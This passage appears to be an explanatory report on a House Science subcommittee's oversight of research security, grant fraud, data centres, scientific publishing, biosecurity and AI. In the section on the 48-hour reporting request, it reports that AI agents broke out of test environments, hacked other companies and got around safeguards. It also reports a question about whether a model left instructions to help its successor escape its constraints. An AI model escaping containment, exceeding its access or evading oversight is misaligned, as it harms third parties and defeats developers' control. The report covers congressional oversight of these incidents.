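On December 18, 2025, the subcommittee questioned four agencies about how they were carrying out NSPM-33 and the CHIPS and Science Act. NSF had taken the most steps that the public record can confirm. Keiser (2025) testified in *Research Security* that the agency now required researchers to certify each year that they did not belong to a malign talent programme. It had also introduced the required training and helped to standardise disclosure forms across the government.

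NSF was still leading 14 departments and agencies in developing a process that would let a university certify its security programme once for all of them. The group had started in October 2024 and hoped to agree on the process in early 2026. Two online tools from the SECURE programme were also still in testing.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, helped NSF and the Energy Department build the training modules. But on September 29 NIH withdrew a notice that would have applied new security requirements to applications from January 2026, according to COGR. Patricia Valdez, NIH's research integrity officer, hoped SECURE would make the agencies' policies more consistent.

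Jay Tilden, the Energy Department's intelligence director, described steady improvement under both Biden and Trump but said a government shutdown and stopgap funding had held the department back. Daniel Evans of NASA and the others assured members that research security was still a high priority. The next month, in a report on whether agencies' security reviews discriminate against particular groups, GAO recommended that NASA and NSF document how they reduce the risks they identify.

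McCormick credited the administration with progress in the past year but complained that universities still found federal guidance "confusing, inconsistent, or incomplete". The difficulty shows in the committee's own charter, where staff wrote that NSF's July 2025 update required all research institutions to have formal security programmes, although NSPM-33 sets a threshold of $50 million.

Sykes (2025), in *Ranking Member Sykes' Opening Statement at Hearing on Research Security*, accused the majority of avoiding oversight of the administration. She objected to the dismissal of inspectors general, who investigate grant fraud, and to a planned 15% cap on indirect costs, the share of a grant that covers overheads. Universities use that money to pay the compliance officers who carry out the security rules. COSSA's *ICYMI* reported that Luz Rivas, another Democrat, feared the cap would hurt smaller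 universities most. Sykes's wish for enough people to apply the rules is compatible with McCormick's wish for clearer ones.

### The GAO request and the False Claims Act

Babin, Obernolte and McCormick had asked GAO on June 24, 2025 to review how agencies and institutions were applying the security guidelines and how to measure whether the guidelines worked, according to the House Science Committee. The second question matters because completed forms and training courses do not show that less research is leaking. GAO does not appear to have published a report in answer, and its January 2026 report on discrimination dealt with a different question. In a 2026 review of its recommendations to the White House science office, GAO pointed out that agencies have difficulty sharing information about security risks, a problem Stoff had described in March 2025.

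Exactly a year after the request, the subcommittee held a hearing on grant fraud and the False Claims Act. The law lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Settlements can be far smaller. Stanford University, for example, agreed to pay $1.9 million over allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign support for its researchers. Stoff calculated that the grants involved were worth more than $14 million, so triple damages could in theory have exceeded $42 million. He thought such settlements were too small to change universities' behaviour.

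Jennifer Springmann of NSF's inspector general's office and Robert Steinau, NASA's acting inspector general, told members that researchers were not properly reporting foreign funding. They argued that this distorts competition for grants, because someone with undisclosed foreign money needs federal support less. McCormick urged the third witness, Brenna Jenny of the Justice Department, to do more to prevent fraud. Sykes countered that the administration was using the Act to punish researchers whose politics it disliked, according to COSSA's *House Science Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Federal Research Funds*. Democrats pressed Jenny on whether diversity programmes could be grounds for a fraud case.

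### Where AI comes in

None of the three hearings was mainly about AI, and AI does not appear in COSSA's account of the June 2026 hearing. In March 2025, Stoff gave the most specific evidence. He counted 676 papers that US-based researchers wrote with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a leading AI centre that has also developed surveillance technology for the police. A broader search for terms such as "facial recognition" found 1,472 US-Chinese papers, 30 of them involving MIT. These techniques have many civilian uses, so the search could not show which projects had helped the Chinese state monitor people.

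Stoff also described the case of Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu worked on research funded with more than $30 million from the Defense Department and NSF while he held positions in China. Stoff warned defence officials in 2019 but saw no action before he left government in 2021. Zhu has since moved to China, where he leads a large AI research effort. Stoff suspected that Zhu had broken grant disclosure rules but said Zhu might not have broken the law.

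Zuber, by contrast, argued that the United States should put more effort into its own research and recruitment. She pointed out that US limits on chip exports had not stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from building a competitive AI model.

By December 2025 NSF was funding two research projects on AI and security. One used AI to find weaknesses in research computer systems, and the other studied security threats to AI research itself. But NSF's new system for checking grant proposals for national security risks was still a pilot that covered only quantum technology. Keiser expected it to expand to other critical technologies later in fiscal 2026 or in 2027, if resources allowed.

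## What has it done about AI since 2025, and what has the minority done?

In the 119th Congress the subcommittee has mostly examined AI's effects on other things, such as electricity demand and scientific publishing. Its February 2026 hearing on AI data centres appears to be the only one it has held mainly about AI. The Research and Technology Subcommittee held the hearings on AI policy itself. Democrats could not call hearings, so they wrote letters. The Democratic leaders of several committees jointly sent the request most relevant to AI safety, and Zoe Lofgren, the full committee's ranking member, sent most of the others alone.

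### Data centres

AI data centres house the chips that train and run AI models, and need large amounts of electricity for computing and cooling. House Science Committee Republicans list three witnesses for the February hearing: Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation; Marsden Hanna, Google's head of energy and sustainability policy; and Eric Masanet, who studies the energy use of computing at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Google builds data centres and sells AI services that run in them, so it had a direct commercial interest in the subject.

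Masanet's earlier research shows why demand is hard to predict. In 2020 he and his colleagues estimated that the computing work done in the world's data centres had grown by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use had grown by only about 6% because equipment had become more efficient. But a 2024 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, to which Masanet contributed, found that American data centres' electricity use had roughly tripled in under a decade, partly because of AI. They used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and the laboratory expected them to use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

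That range is wide enough to matter for policy. If utilities build for the high estimate and demand follows the low one, customers could pay for unneeded power plants. If they build too little, prices could rise and new data centres could wait years for a connection.

The subcommittee can examine only some questions about data centres' electricity demand. The full committee oversees the Energy Department's laboratories, so it can ask how well the government measures that demand and what research might reduce it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles most legislation on electricity markets and the grid.

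Data centres had become an election issue by November. Voters opposed them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

### Scientific publishing

On April 15, 2026, the subcommittee held a hearing on the state of scientific publishing. AI was one of several concerns, along with research that other scientists cannot reproduce, competition with China, and paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on an author list. COSSA's *House SST Investigation and Oversight Subcommittee Holds Hearing* lists the witnesses as Carl Maxwell of the Association of American Publishers; Kate Travis of Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers; and Jason Owen-Smith of the University of Michigan, whose institute studies what research spending produces.

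Paper mills were a serious problem before chatbots became common. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time. Most were in journals published by Hindawi, which paper mills had exploited. Language models make paper mills cheaper to run because they can produce a plausible paper in minutes. They also cause errors in honest work, for example when an author copies a reference to an article that does not exist.

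Rich McCormick, the subcommittee's chair, wanted to enforce standards of credibility to keep out such AI "hallucinations", falsified findings and other misconduct. Emilia Sykes, the ranking member, talked mainly about the Trump administration, criticising its cuts to research and its 2025 executive order on "gold standard science". The order tells agencies to rely on transparent, reproducible research, an aim few scientists oppose, but it puts political appointees in charge of enforcement. Critics fear that appointees could use the order to dismiss findings they dislike.

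Another dispute was over federal money for publishing and subscription fees. Many journals charge authors a fee to publish a paper that anyone can read for free, and researchers often pay it from federal grants. The president's 2027 budget request proposed restricting the use of federal money for both kinds of fees. Sykes warned that this would "pull the rug out from under the research field". Maxwell's members collect the fees, so they had a financial interest in the outcome.

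Restricting fees could help or hurt efforts to stop fake papers. Journals that earn a fee for each article have a reason to accept more articles, and predatory publishers accept almost anything. But reputable journals use the income to pay for editing and checks on misconduct. Members also discussed open access as a security question, because foreign competitors can read free papers as easily as Americans can.

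### Biotechnology and biosecurity

The subcommittee held a hearing on September 16, 2026, about how to keep the United States ahead in biotechnology while preventing accidents and attacks. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026), the witnesses were Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University. McCormick and Brian Babin, the full committee's chair, gave opening statements.

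AI matters to biosecurity because people without training can use language models to learn laboratory methods, and specialised models can help design proteins or genetic sequences. One safeguard is for companies that make DNA to order to check each sequence and customer for signs of danger. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that do this. It also gave CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, a role in assessing whether advanced models could help someone make biological weapons.

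Even so, AI was probably a secondary topic. Committee staff filed the hearing under global competitiveness, oversight and research security, but not under "Artificial Intelligence", a label they use for other hearings. The subcommittee does not appear to have held another AI hearing by early December. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that most members of Congress left Washington that week until after the November election.

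### Who held the hearings on AI policy?

Jay Obernolte's Research and Technology Subcommittee handled the broader questions. On April 8, 2025, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Hearings*, it held *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, about the Chinese AI company. On January 14, 2026, it questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, as the only witness at *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*. On December 1, it held *Innovation at Work*, a hearing on AI's benefits with four witnesses, including the mathematician Terence Tao.

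The January hearing touched on a major dispute in AI policy, whether federal law should override state AI laws. Lofgren objected to blocking state laws while Congress passed none of its own, according to WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*.

### The request for reports within 48 hours

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Twenty-nine House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked the two companies' chief executives for an explanation in writing on August 10 and called for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). They sent OpenAI 23 questions, with answers due by August 24. According to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026), one question was whether a model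 had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

On October 28, Democratic leaders of the House committees responsible for AI made a more ambitious request. They asked five leading AI companies to report "misalignment" and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Misalignment means that an AI system acts on goals its developers did not intend. Lofgren and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the ranking member of the Energy and Commerce Committee, each announced the request in a press release. The Democrats argued that Congress had to fill gaps in AI governance but needed "the best information available" to do it well.

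House Science Committee Democrats list the request on the subcommittee's web page, but the subcommittee did not make it.

The five companies had no legal duty to answer the request, and none appears to have done so publicly. But the Democrats made it six days before the midterm elections, when the companies had reason to expect that the same Democrats might soon be able to issue subpoenas.

Any such system depends heavily on how it defines an incident. If companies must report only actual harm, Congress will not hear about an agent that escaped its test environment and then did nothing. If they must report every unexpected action, the serious cases could get lost among thousands of trivial ones. A short deadline gives other companies time to protect themselves, but after two days a developer may know little about what went wrong.

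### What Republicans have wanted

Republican members do not appear to have responded publicly to the 48-hour request, but at least one influential Republican on the full committee, Rep. Jay Obernolte, supports the general idea. He and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would legally require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. Obernolte's office says the requirements would depend on a developer's size and include risk management, independent audits and continuing assessments. The bill would also set a single national standard for reporting catastrophic risks, so that companies would not face different rules in each state.

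Obernolte's deadline is close to the one the Democrats chose. The bill would give companies 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", down from 15 days in his earlier and broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Three of the four triggers in the bill's definition of such an incident do not require harm to have happened, so companies would have to report some near misses.

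The two parties' proposals differ more in legal force than in timing. The Democrats could ask for reports immediately but could not require them, while Obernolte's version would be binding if Congress passed it. The national standard may make passage harder because Lofgren objects to overriding state laws.

House Speaker Mike Johnson was more reluctant to regulate. In mid-September he called for safe AI development but said companies could choose to slow down on their own, according to NPR. He opposed a moratorium because he feared the United States would lose its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately.

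Other House panels also questioned AI companies across party lines. On August 3, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models had got around safeguards and why the company had not noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). McCormick and Sykes do not appear to have made a similar joint request, although the full committee's responsibility for NIST gave them a reason to ask what the government had learned about testing such models.

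### Demands to the Commerce and Energy Departments

On October 16, Lofgren alone sent letters to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Energy Secretary Chris Wright about her unanswered requests. She told Lutnick that his department had not produced "a single responsive document" or formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. Lutnick took office in February 2025, so this covers almost his entire tenure. She set a deadline of November 6, three days after the election, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026).

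Lofgren's announcement does not name NIST or CAISI, but both belong to the Commerce Department, which she complained had answered none of her requests. By her account, then, any request she made to the department about either of them in that period went unanswered.

In her letter to Wright, Lofgren warned more clearly about what would happen if Democrats won. She wrote that a lack of cooperation would not block the committee's oversight "permanently" and would strengthen its commitment to using every tool it had. On October 15 she had also pressed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over unanswered requests, and on October 19 she and fellow Democrat Gabe Amo demanded answers from NOAA about its future weather satellites.

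Republicans also had questions for Lutnick. On June 12 his department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Six days later, Republicans Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu asked for the decision's legal basis, the technical tests behind it and the criteria for restricting models. They worried that the decision could set an important precedent for AI regulation, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Liccardo's office. The four wrote as individual members, not for the subcommittee.

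### Orders to keep records

On November 12, after the election, Lofgren alone wrote to more than 30 companies, individuals and federal agencies and told them to preserve their records. The private recipients had ties to investigations the committee's Democrats were already running. They included the minerals company USA Rare Earth and the climate scientists John Christy and Judith Curry, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). Lofgren did not present the letters as part of an inquiry into AI.

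She warned private recipients that the committee might treat a failure to comply as deliberate obstruction. Her letters could not compel anyone, but the Federal Records Act already requires agencies to keep their records, and destroying evidence to obstruct a congressional investigation can be a crime. The letters also make it harder for recipients to claim later that they did not know the committee wanted the material.

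### Nvidia and the Commerce Department

Lofgren's letter of December 2, which she also sent alone, concerned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had recently announced a review of how the department oversees exports of advanced chips. Lofgren asked the office to extend the review to Lutnick and other senior officials. Her questions, set out in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026), included:

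- whether Lutnick had told a senior official to intervene for Nvidia in an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys its chips;
- whether Lutnick had passed private information about Nvidia or export controls to Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to run;
- whether Cantor Fitzgerald's interests had influenced the enforcement of export controls;
- what trades President Trump and his immediate family had made in Nvidia shares over the past two years, and whether their interests had affected enforcement.

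Lofgren's questions about Lutnick are not findings. At a Senate hearing the next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Neither statement answers Lofgren's questions.

An inspector general was a sensible choice for this request because the House Foreign Affairs Committee, not the Science Committee, has the main responsibility for export controls, and inspectors general have a legal right to their own department's records. But the office had no permanent head, and Duane Townsend, who was temporarily doing the job, would have to investigate the secretary of his own department. Lofgren could ask him to expand the review but could not require him to.

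### The new majority in January 2027

Democrats take control of the House and Senate on January 3, 2027. Lofgren announced the day after the election that she would seek to chair the full committee, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). If she gets the job and the committee keeps its current rules, she will be able to issue subpoenas for her unanswered requests without a committee vote.

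That would help most with existing documents, such as the Commerce Department's records or a company's reports on past incidents. A subpoena can demand evidence for an investigation, but it can't turn the 48-hour request into a permanent reporting system. A general duty to report future incidents would need a law such as the FRONTIER Act, which would also have to pass the Senate and avoid or survive a veto by President Trump.

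The Science Committee will have competition for AI investigations, since several committees could claim parts of the work. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists lawmakers' plans under headings that include AI companies, Nvidia and chips, data centres, and government science and technology. Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

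Lofgren's stated priorities are mostly about repairing federal science. Before the election, the committee's Democrats hoped to reverse what they saw as the administration's damage to research while continuing work that both parties support (Daniel, 2026, *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress' House Science Committee*). A week after the election, Lofgren said the committee had "a lot to cover" amid the cuts to research (FedScoop, 2026, *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). In an interview with Curwood and Doering, she outlined issues for January that included the EPA and climate science (2026, *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?*).
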